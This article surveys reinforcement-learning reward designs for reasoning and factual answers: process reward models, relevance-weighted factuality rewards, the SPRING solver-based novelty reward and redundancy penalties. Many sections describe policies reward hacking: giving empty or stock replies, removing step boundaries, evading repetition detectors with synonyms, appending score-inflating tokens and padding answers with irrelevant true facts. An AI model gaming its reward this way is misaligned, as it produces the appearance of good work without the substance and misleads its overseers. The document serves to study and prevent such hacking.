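The 53.3 average depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems on which the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two each scored 60%. Without AMC23, the three averages for that policy lie between 45.3 and 46.0. For the other two policies, the combined reward still has the highest average without AMC23.

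### What the minimum left open

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the PRM alone, the model began reward hacking at update 270. It gave the empty and irrelevant replies described earlier, which earned reward because of checker errors.

Another failure came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each return. Calculating it per step penalized solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to omit blank lines. Since blank lines marked the boundaries between steps, the whole solution then counted as one step. Calculating the baseline per token avoided this.

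One collapse occurred in a run with doubled process rewards. At update 361, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that ended in the correct answer and passed the answer check. By update 365, accuracy had crashed. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving those responses zero reward. The model then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which the program did not detect.

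*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reran the PURE training code with two 14-billion-parameter PRMs trained on the same solutions, one with human step labels and one without labels. With the human-labeled PRM, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, and the policies ended up writing almost nothing. The PRM without labels caused no visible reward hacking in the two Qwen2.5-Math policies over 532 updates. How long using the minimum prevents reward hacking evidently depends a great deal on the PRM.

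After about 100 updates with the PRM without labels, the third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, began to write one correct step and stop. For the equation $|2n-7| = 3$, it wrote only that there are two cases, $2n-7 = 3$ and $2n-7 = -3$, and scored 0.99. For a problem about counting the triangles with exactly two equal sides that can be made from a list of lengths, it wrote only the triangle inequality and scored 0.94. Both steps are true and relevant, and the first also makes progress. A perfect correctness checker would score them just as highly. Because the reward was the minimum of the step scores, more steps could not raise it.

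Outcome rewards have had mixed results against this hacking, though they should in principle prevent it because an unfinished solution has no answer to reward. Cheng and colleagues found that using outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. In the 2026 rerun, the same proportion did not reliably delay the hacking, and when the smallest policy was trained with the human-labeled PRM, adding outcome rewards made it collapse earlier. The researchers suggest that a larger proportion or different weights might work better.

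Another option is to withdraw the process reward partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies models that edit video by calling tools and receive process rewards for habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the results. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Each inspection may have been reasonable, but together they used up the limited number of actions. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, against 0.559 with the outcome reward alone, so here too the repaired process reward added little.

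### High scores without right answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, removed the outcome reward to see what a policy would learn from PRM scores alone. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from Skywork, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM that estimates the chance of success. In the other, it was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which locates the first error.

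In the Skywork run, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3 or 4%. In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy ended up giving the same response to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

These runs show that PRM scores can approach their maximum without any improvement in the answers. AIME problems are far too hard for a policy of this size, so the runs can't show whether either PRM would have helped on easier problems.

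The researchers then asked how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The original policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. Training had therefore raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that:

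$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

Rewording itself probably explains little of the drop, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. The 57% of the gain that remained after rewording doesn't measure better reasoning, since almost all of the answers were still wrong.

The two runs failed for different reasons. Skywork gave high scores to elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning, which is a checker error. In a separate, more direct test of this weakness, Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens to append to flawed solutions. The tokens, mostly formatting and connectives such as "Therefore", raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model's average score on eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The same search raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by only 0.06 and lowered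 the Qwen PRM's score. The Qwen PRM's high score for the stock opening sentence is harder to call an error, because the model was meant to find mistakes and the sentence contains none.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much the scores depended on the question. The Qwen PRM and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM both reacted much more strongly to a solution that contradicted the question than to one that was unrelated to it. Changing the numbers in a question so that the solution contradicted it lowered Qwen's average score by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. Substituting an unrelated question lowered them by only 0.32 and 0.20. (In their discussion, they describe Skywork as the more sensitive of the two to this change, which doesn't match these averages.) Deleting the question lowered the scores by 0.07 and 0.20.

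## True but irrelevant facts in long answers

Outside mathematics, a model that answers an open-ended factual question in several paragraphs can also collect reward for true statements about something else. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, encountered this problem while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, to make fewer factual errors. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law instead. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was detailed and accurate but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

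The researchers also describe an extreme version, in which a model recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Such a model would be useless but would score very well on accuracy and detail. In their paper, first released in August 2025, they test a remedy by training the same model with and without a relevance reward.

### From an answer to a score

No rule can compare several paragraphs of prose with a known answer, so Chen and colleagues used VeriScore, an existing tool for checking long answers. A language model first splits the answer into claims, short statements that a search could confirm or refute. The sentence "Bellevue Hospital, founded in 1736 as an almshouse, is in Manhattan" might give one claim each about the date, the original purpose and the location. VeriScore then runs a Google search for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support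 it. The original program took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, so Chen and colleagues ran the work in parallel and cut the time to less than five seconds. They scored only the final answer, not the reasoning the model wrote before it.

Let $T$ be the number of claims in an answer and $F$ the number that the search results support. Factual precision is $F/T$. The reward is

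$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

where $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third is the relevance reward. The judge is the original Llama model, before any of this training. Its prompt tells it to write its own answer to the question first, and then to decide which of the two is better.

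Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that, because of the added 1, an answer with more claims scores higher at the same precision. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with forty scores 0.98. Even the precision term therefore gives the policy some reason to add true claims.

Suppose the policy writes two answers to the question about Wildes. One makes 10 true claims about Wildes and beats the reference answer. The other makes 40 true claims about immigration law and loses to the reference answer. The table gives each answer's reward under the weights that Chen and colleagues tried.

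| Detail weight λ | Relevance weight μ | 10 relevant claims | 40 irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.976 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.933 | 1.013 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.009 | 0.976 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.033 | 1.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.249 | 1.347 |

The irrelevant answer scores higher without the relevance reward. Adding that reward puts the relevant answer ahead as long as the detail weight $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the extra claims add 0.13 through the detail term alone, more than the 0.1 reward for beating the reference answer.

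Even in the rows where the relevant answer wins, its margin is small. If the search fails to support one of the ten claims about Wildes, then with $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$ the relevant answer's score drops to 0.918 and it loses again. Mistakes like that are likely, because a model has much less information about one attorney than about immigration law in general.

### What each part of the reward taught the model

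Chen and colleagues taught the model the answer format on about 3,000 examples and then trained it with a version of GRPO on about 4,000 synthetic questions. The results below are averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so the original model's rate is 50% by definition.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
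|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision + detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision + relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

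The precision reward alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims. The model also made more supported claims than before, so it didn't reach high precision by saying less. But GPT-4o judged its answers worse than the original model's.

In the next row, with a reward for detail, precision rose by almost five points and the win rate fell to 36.9%. The rise in precision is surprising, because every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. The researchers found that the answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. That accounts for both changes, because general statements are plentiful and easy to get right.

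Adding the relevance reward to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. When a light detail reward was also added, the model gave somewhat fuller answers and the win rate stayed above 50%. With a heavier detail reward, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but the win rate fell below 50% again, as the worked example would suggest.

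Chen and colleagues also trained a model with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers prepared in advance. They picked the pairs by precision and checked that the two answers in each pair had similar lengths. This model reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the model with the relevance reward, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The training method differs too, so this is weaker evidence than the table. Still, precision did not reflect the large difference in quality between the two models' answers.

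### How much the relevance reward explains

The judge behind the relevance reward compares the general quality of whole answers and doesn't mark individual claims as irrelevant. An answer could win because it is better organized, even if it contains ten off-topic facts, and those facts then raise $F$ without a penalty. For the same reason, a high win rate could reflect better organization rather than greater relevance.

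The average of 54.4% also depends heavily on two of the six test sets. The model won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact, which asks for several paragraphs about a particular thing, and 59.8% on biographies, but it averaged 50.4% on the other four. This more modest result is still roughly what the reward was meant to achieve, since Chen and colleagues describe it as a guardrail against making the answers worse.

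The judges used for training and evaluation are different language models, and VeriScore also used different models in the two stages. This makes it less likely that the policy merely learned the quirks of one scorer. The researchers did no human evaluation because checking long answers by hand is expensive (they cite an estimate of $4 per answer). The evidence that relevance fell and then recovered therefore consists of GPT-4o's preferences and the researchers' reading of the answers.

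Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment independently in October 2026 and found no measurable benefit from the relevance reward. They trained the same Llama model once without the reward and once with it, then counted only claims that were both supported and relevant. On biographies, precision was 31.6% without the reward and 30.1% with it. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, it was 47.1% without the reward and 47.2% with it. The judge preferred the trained model's answer only about a third of the time, so the relevance reward contributed about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3.

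This is a weak test of what one part of the reward does, though, because the training barely changed the model. They ran 400 updates, 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Ordinary precision hardly changed in either run, whereas Chen and colleagues had raised it from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies.

In a more informative part of the same study, Amatya and colleagues used a language model to label each claim as relevant or irrelevant. They call a supported but irrelevant claim filler. For every model that wrote at length, between 36% and 46% of biographies contained filler. Answers with more filler claims also received higher rewards, whether or not the reward included the relevance term.

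Some of the paper's examples closely resemble the Wildes case. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model trained without the relevance reward wrote that it had no information, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term for this answer was 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China, and the precision term was 0.84.

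These answers also show that the reward works badly when the model can't answer a question. A plain admission of ignorance contains no factual claims, so $F$ and $T$ are both zero and it scores 0, or 0.1 if the judge prefers it. A few paragraphs on garden design raise the score to 0.93. For the bare admission to score higher by winning the comparison, $\mu$ would have to exceed 0.93, more than nine times the weight Chen and colleagues used.

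Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their counts don't show that the model learned it. The original Llama averaged 1.4 filler claims per biography, and the model trained with the full reward averaged 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. Most of the filler was already present in the original model's answers. The reward does favour filler, but it would take a longer training run to see how much that changes the model's answers.

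The counts are probably too high as well. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, their labels matched the language model's for 99% of the claims it had labelled relevant, but only 55% of those it had labelled irrelevant.

### Averaging over the reasoning

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, took a different route. They score the reasoning instead of the finished answer, and they use questions with known answers. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages as evidence. A checking model gives each sentence of the reasoning a score $s_j$, which is 1 if the evidence entails the sentence, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. For $N$ sentences, the reward is

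$$R = A + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The step scores are averaged, so length alone doesn't pay. The choice of evidence also does some of the work of a relevance reward. A sentence about immigration law would get 0 if the passages didn't mention it, and would pull the average down.

A true detail from the passages scores 1 whether or not it helps. A policy therefore scores 1 if it copies five sentences from the evidence and then answers wrongly, and it gets the same score if it answers correctly after reasoning that the checker labels neutral.

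Li and Ng also change how training assigns credit within an attempt. If the attempt has a negative advantage, they reverse the advantage's sign for sentences that the evidence supports. Training then encourages sound steps in failed attempts instead of discouraging them. It also encourages supported sentences that are irrelevant to the question, and does so more strongly when the attempt is worse.

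Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 such questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its accuracy at telling correct from false answers on the HaluEval benchmark rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary training on right answers would have produced some of that gain, but their method beat plain GRPO on both benchmarks when trained on the same data. The responses were about as long as plain GRPO's, so there was no obvious padding. Li and Ng didn't measure how many of the supported sentences were relevant.

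*FARCA* (2026) keeps the average but weights each factual claim in the reasoning by its reliability. It also scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, which doubles the gap between right and wrong answers. However, a well-documented fact can be reliable but still irrelevant.

### Giving claims different weights

The more direct fix is to score each claim for relevance. If only relevant claims counted towards $F$, the precision term for the forty facts about immigration law would be 0 instead of 0.976. Amatya and colleagues suggest rewards of this kind as future work. But if nearly half of the claims labelled irrelevant are in fact relevant, as in their own audit, training on those labels would also teach the model to leave out information the user wanted.

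In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) weighted claims by importance when evaluating answers, using GPT-4o to label each claim vital, okay or less important to the question. They then made the key fact false in answers to questions with a single right answer, changing as little else as possible. Ordinary precision fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%, because the key fact was one claim among about 22. Precision on the vital claims alone fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

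Deleting the key fact instead of falsifying it left both kinds of precision almost unchanged, since a missing claim can't be wrong. To detect the deletion, Wanner and colleagues had to check the answers against a list of vital facts drawn from source documents. The share of those facts that the answers covered fell from 52.4% to 27.5%. Labeling facts as vital helped much less on open-ended requests such as biographies, because it isn't clear which facts about a person matter most. Wanner and colleagues leave open where numerical weights should come from.

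In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) weight facts by importance when measuring how much an answer covers. They extract reference facts from retrieved documents, and a language model rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1, then add them with chosen weights to get the fact's importance. With equal weights of one half, a fact rated 5 on both has an importance of 1, and a fact rated 2 on both has 0.25. If these are the only two reference facts, an answer that includes only the first covers half of the facts but 80% of the total importance.

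Coverage has its own weakness as a reward, because an extra claim can raise it but never lower it. On LongFact, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite covered 44.4% of the reference facts, weighted equally, while making about eight claims per reference fact. GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% with about five claims per fact, and its precision was ten points higher.

Several training methods combine the two measures or set a minimum for relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards truthfulness together with coverage of a checklist of facts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives the whole answer −1 if its relevance score is below a threshold, and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. Above the threshold, the penalty for an irrelevant claim is no larger than for a relevant one. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares rewards for covering a list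 of points written for each question. Rewarding coverage without a constraint made answers less well supported by the evidence. But a softer combination of coverage and support generalized better to an unfamiliar benchmark than a strict rule that withheld the reward from any answer with an unsupported sentence.

The most thoroughly tested of these designs comes from customer support. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to answer questions about a company's referral program. They took relevance from what human operators had told customers in the same situation. A checking agent split each operator's reply into claims and compared them with the company's documents and customer records. It could fully verify about three quarters of them, and only those became targets for the model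 to cover. The core of the reward is

$$R = p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

where $p$ is the precision of the model's claims against the evidence it retrieved, and $c$ is its coverage of the targets, adjusted for whether it dealt with the customer's need. An answer made up entirely of true but irrelevant facts has $p = 1$ and $c = 0$, and earns 0.3. Full coverage raises that to 1. Since coverage multiplies precision, no quantity of irrelevant facts can make up for missing targets. Once an answer has covered the targets, though, extra true claims can still dilute a false one.

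Stoianov and colleagues first tried simpler rewards. They used language models to judge how often the answers contained hallucinations (unsupported or distorted claims, or breaches of the response rules) and how often they addressed the customer's need.

| Reward | Answers with hallucinations (%) | Need addressed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8 | 61.8 |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7 | 86.8 |
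| Harmonic mean of the two | 32.5 | 68.3 |

In a later version of the reward, replacing the harmonic mean with the formula above cut hallucinations from 17.2% to 12.3% and left the second measure about the same. A direct penalty for missing the customer's need, combined with specific checks based on errors that human reviewers had found, helped most with the second measure, raising it by 10 points. The final model addressed the need less often than the same model trained to imitate GPT-5.5 (71.5% against 80.4%), but it also hallucinated less (8.6% against 13.6%).

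Unlike Chen and colleagues, they also had people check the answers, and they tested the system on real customers. In a randomized trial, it closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours, so the model wasn't just ending conversations early. That trial compared two entire systems, so most of the gain may not come from the reward. In an earlier trial, the imitation-trained model closed 82.2% of conversations and the final model closed 84.4%. Human reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the imitation-trained model's conversations and 0.9% of the final model's.

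## Rewarding only deductions that add something new

Relevance labels depend on a judge's opinion, and judges often get them wrong. In a logic puzzle, a program can check exactly whether a step adds anything to the earlier steps, which is a narrower question than relevance. Ali and colleagues built a training method called SPRING on that test in September 2026.

### How the solver labels a step

In SPRING, the policy first translates the puzzle's clues into formulas. It then writes each deduction as an English sentence followed by a formula, and finally gives its answer. Z3, a solver that decides whether a set of constraints can all be true together, checks each formula.

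Let $D$ be the general rules of the puzzle (for example, that each person lives in exactly one house), $C$ the clues, and $P_{t-1}$ the formulas that the policy has already written, leaving out any that caused a contradiction. The notation $A \models z$ means that $z$ must be true if everything in $A$ is true. To test this, Z3 adds the negation of $z$ to $A$. If the result can't all be true, $z$ follows from $A$. The formula $z_t$ at step $t$ is then

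- valid if $D \cup C \models z_t$ and $z_t$ is consistent with $D \cup C$;
- tautological if $D \models z_t$, so that it would hold whatever the clues were;
- novel if it is valid, not tautological, not equivalent to any single clue, and $D \cup P_{t-1} \not\models z_t$;
- contradictory if $D$, $C$, $P_{t-1}$ and $z_t$ can't all be true.

The novelty test checks whether a step already follows from the rules and the earlier steps, without using the clues. Every valid step follows from the rules and clues together, so no valid step could pass if the test included the clues.

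In one of Ali and colleagues' examples, Alice, Bob and Carol live in three houses in a row, and each has one pet and one drink. The clues are that Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat owner, that Bob drinks tea, that the person in house 2 drinks tea, that Carol owns the fish, that the dog owner drinks coffee, and that Bob doesn't drink coffee. If a policy wrote the following formulas in this order, the definitions would give these labels.

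| Formula | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tea is in house 1, 2 or 3 | tautological | The rules alone imply it |
| Bob is in house 2 | novel | It combines two clues |
| Alice is not in house 3 | novel | Someone lives to her right |
| Alice is in house 1 | valid, not novel | The previous two steps leave no other house |
| Tea is in house 2 | valid, not novel | It repeats a clue |
| Bob drinks coffee | contradictory | A clue rules it out |

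"Alice is in house 1" is part of the answer, but it earns no credit for novelty because it follows from earlier steps by elimination. If the policy had left out "Alice is not in house 3", the same formula would have been novel.

### From labels to a reward

The reward combines these labels with credit for the answer:

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + (0.5 + 0.5a)\,r_{\text{proc}}$$

$$r_{\text{base}} = 0.60a + 0.15p + 0.10f, \qquad r_{\text{proc}} = 0.40n + 0.30s - 0.15c$$

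Here $a$ is the accuracy of the answer, $p$ is 1 if a program can parse the output, and $f$ is 1 if the output follows the required format. In the process reward, $n$ measures novelty, $s$ measures how consistent the formulas are with the final answer, and $c$ measures contradictions. If the translated clues contradict each other, the policy gets only $r_{\text{base}}$.

Ali and colleagues describe $n$ as the extent to which a trace adds new content, but they give no formula for it in the main text or the appendix. If $n$ is the share of formulas that are novel, it can't exceed 1, and a wrong answer with a perfect process reward earns 0.60, less than the 0.85 for a right answer with no process reward. If $n$ is a count, a wrong answer after four novel steps could earn 1.20, and each further novel step would add 0.20. A count would therefore bring back the incentive to pad, though only with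 new material.

The solver also relies on the policy's own translation of the clues. If the translation is wrong but still has one solution, the policy can earn credit for valid, novel deductions about a different puzzle. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the process reward becomes less informative when the translation is poor.

### Results on three kinds of puzzle

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and Phi-4-Reasoning, which has 14 billion. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles like the one about the three houses, and a puzzle counts as solved only if every cell of the grid is right. AR-LSAT has multiple-choice reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. In Knights and Knaves, some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the task is to work out which type each character is.

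The table gives the percentage solved. The outcome-only column shows the better of two baselines, one that reasoned in plain English and one that used SPRING's alternating format.

| Benchmark | Model | Outcome only | SPRING without novelty | Full SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Qwen3-1.7B | 38.57 | 19.28 | 54.00 |
| ZebraLogic | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.28 | 61.42 | 73.71 |
| ZebraLogic | Qwen3-8B | 70.85 | 69.42 | 77.85 |
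| ZebraLogic | Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.00 | 53.71 | 55.71 |
| AR-LSAT | Qwen3-1.7B | 35.65 | 42.61 | 47.04 |
| AR-LSAT | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.52 | 67.39 | 72.17 |
| AR-LSAT | Qwen3-8B | 67.28 | 56.52 | 73.91 |
| AR-LSAT | Phi-4-Reasoning | 29.12 | 27.39 | 34.34 |
| Knights and Knaves | Qwen3-1.7B | 73.57 | 78.57 | 85.28 |
| Knights and Knaves | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 76.57 | 82.85 | 88.71 |
| Knights and Knaves | Qwen3-8B | 77.14 | 87.14 | 93.14 |
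| Knights and Knaves | Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.42 | 83.57 | 89.28 |

The full reward scored highest in all 12 comparisons, beating the outcome-only baseline by 5 to 16 points. Without the novelty term, SPRING beat that baseline in seven cases and lost in five. The scores are averages over three runs, and the standard deviations for SPRING are about 1 point or less, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

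The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had the largest drop. Without the novelty term, it solved 19.28% of the ZebraLogic puzzles instead of 54.00%, but the share of individual cells it filled in correctly barely changed, from 59.87% to 59.62%.

Even with the full reward, the 4-billion-parameter model solved only 20% of the largest ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with 92% of the small ones. The average number of novel steps rose from 2.8 on small puzzles to 4.9 on large ones, then fell to 2.1 on the largest.

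### Removing one term and removing two

Ali and colleagues also tried removing both the novelty reward and the contradiction penalty for the 4-billion-parameter model on ZebraLogic. The step counts below include both sentences and formulas, so 22 steps contain about 11 deductions.

| Reward | Puzzles solved (%) | Steps, solved puzzles | Steps, failed puzzles | Contradictions per 100 steps, failed puzzles |
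|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPRING | 73.71 | 22.37 | 9.39 | 0.46 |
| Without novelty | 61.42 | 35.20 | 49.10 | 6.77 |
| Without novelty or contradictions | 66.14 | 34.82 | 11.23 | 2.52 |

With the novelty reward, the model's successful solutions were about a third shorter. This is more consistent with a novelty score based on the share of formulas that are novel than with one based on the number of novel formulas, since a count would have rewarded writing more.

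The low average length of the failed traces is less impressive than it looks, because 40 of the 184 puzzles that the full version failed had no usable output, and empty traces lower the average.

Removing the novelty reward alone did more harm than removing both terms. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty for contradictions discourages bad steps without giving the policy enough guidance towards good ones. That could explain the lower accuracy, but it doesn't explain why a policy that loses reward for contradictions would write more of them. Formulas that don't parse account for part of the difference, because Z3 can't find contradictions in them. In failed traces, 39% of formulas didn't parse when both terms were missing, compared with 24% when only the novelty reward was. But among the formulas that did parse, 18% were invalid without the novelty reward and 9% without either term.

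Dilution is another possible cause. If $c$ is the share of formulas that contradict something, adding true steps lowers it, and without the novelty term those steps can be repeats. Failed traces of 49 steps would fit this explanation. However, Ali and colleagues don't give a formula for $c$ either, and they tested removing both terms on only one model and one benchmark.

The version without either term solved 66.14% of the puzzles, the same as the outcome-only baseline in the same format. In this experiment, adding the contradiction penalty alone lowered accuracy by almost 5 points, while adding both terms raised it by more than 7. The researchers didn't test the novelty reward without the penalty, so we don't know whether it would have done as well on its own.

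Ali and colleagues also didn't test a reward for validity alone, so SPRING doesn't directly compare rewarding correctness with rewarding novelty. The version without novelty is not a correctness reward because it gives no credit for valid steps, although it does penalize false ones. When a puzzle has exactly one solution, every statement about the arrangement is either true in that solution or contradicts the clues. In the traces they show in detail, every formula that parsed was either valid or contradictory. A direct comparison would replace the share of novel formulas with the share of valid ones and keep the rest of the reward the same.

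Two other projects did reward validity, using Z3 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but neither compared it with novelty. *Logic-Verified GRPO* rewarded each step for formal validity. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points with either this reward or an outcome reward. The main difference was on questions where the right answer is "unknown" because no proof exists. The model trained on step validity got 55.6% of these right, compared with 41.7% before training and 38.9% after training on outcomes alone. Those percentages would fit a test with as few as 36 such questions, so the difference may be only a few answers. *Rubric as Reward* separated step validity from softer criteria, such as whether the reasoning used the premises and was complete. Rewarding the criteria that a machine could check gave the highest accuracy, 51.8% on 166 hard questions, which was 6.6 points above the baseline. Rewarding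 valid steps evidently doesn't always ruin a policy when the reward also includes the answer.

### New information that doesn't help

A novelty reward removes several of the easiest ways to pad a trace. Once a trace has established that a numerator is 14, repeating this or adding "or Paris is in Peru" to it earns no further reward. But a new deduction can still be irrelevant, as the height example shows.

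The question there is whether A is taller than D, and the 21 detours compare eight other people, E to L. Suppose the policy starts with the pair furthest apart in height order and writes "E is taller than L". Z3 accepts this in one step because it checks only whether the clues imply the formula. The policy then writes the next widest comparisons, "E is taller than K" and "F is taller than L", and continues down to pairs with one person between them, such as E and G.

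All 21 comparisons are novel. To derive "E is taller than G" from other comparisons, a solver would need "E is taller than F" and "F is taller than G". Both are clues, which the novelty test leaves out. Neither appears in the earlier steps, which contain only comparisons with gaps at least as wide as the one between E and G.

If the policy writes the same 21 comparisons from the narrowest gap to the widest, only 11 are novel. These are the six pairs with one person between them and the five with two. Every wider comparison follows from those 11. The novelty credit for a set of facts therefore depends on their order, and the policy gets more credit by stating weaker facts first. Even "the numerator is 14 or Paris is in Peru" can count as novel if it comes before "the numerator is 14", provided the solver's language includes statements about Paris.

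Padding a proof with novel detours would raise SPRING's novelty score if the score is a count of new deductions, but would leave it unchanged if the score is the share of deductions that are new. Summed and averaged correctness rewards differ in the same way.

Rewarding novelty works much better for puzzles with one solution. In the three-house puzzle, the rules allow 6 ways to place the people, 6 for the pets and 6 for the drinks, or 216 arrangements. A novel step must rule out at least one arrangement that earlier steps left open, and a valid step can never rule out the solution, so a trace can contain at most 215 novel steps. A sensible solution needs only a few. Since the answer is the whole arrangement, every novel step also brings the trace closer to the answer. Knights and Knaves works the same way, because the answer includes every character.

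This may explain much of SPRING's success, but the results don't fully match the argument. Novelty should help least on AR-LSAT, because its questions ask about particular options and a scenario can have many valid arrangements, so a new deduction may be irrelevant to those options. But removing novelty from the reward lowered accuracy by 4 to 17 points there, compared with about 6 on Knights and Knaves and 2 to 35 on ZebraLogic. ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves also have no counterpart to the eight extra people, so results on them can't show whether a policy would learn to collect new but irrelevant facts.

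### Penalizing sentences that resemble earlier ones

Most reasoning has no formulas for a solver to check, so other methods estimate redundancy. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions from supplied passages. A checking model gave each sentence of the reasoning a reward of 1 if the passages supported it and −1 if they didn't. These rewards applied only when the answer was right; otherwise, every token got −1.

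Even so, policies wrote supported sentences that added nothing new. For example, when asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed the first and Henri Colpi the second, usually adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both men's dates of birth but never compared them.

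To discourage this, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two sentences are. For each sentence, the program finds the most similar earlier one. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the passages support the new sentence, it counts as a repeat. Its reward is then

$$\max(0,\ 1 - 0.2L)$$

where $L$ is the number of sentences so far that have repeated the same earlier sentence, including the new one. The first repeat earns 0.8, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. Training still discourages a repeat that earns less than the average token reward for the question, even though its reward is not negative.

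Nie and colleagues also tried counting every earlier sentence above the similarity threshold. This gave heavier penalties in long reasoning, where several related sentences can each be useful. Among penalized traces of more than 500 tokens, the simpler count gave the larger penalty in 71% of cases.

Adding the penalty had a small effect. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy across five question sets from 61.1% to 62.3%, measured by word overlap with the known answer. The share of answers that the passages supported rose from 77.9% to 79.8%. The standard deviations were around 1 point, so neither gain is very reliable. Removing a separate penalty for repeated strings of words had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 54.7%.

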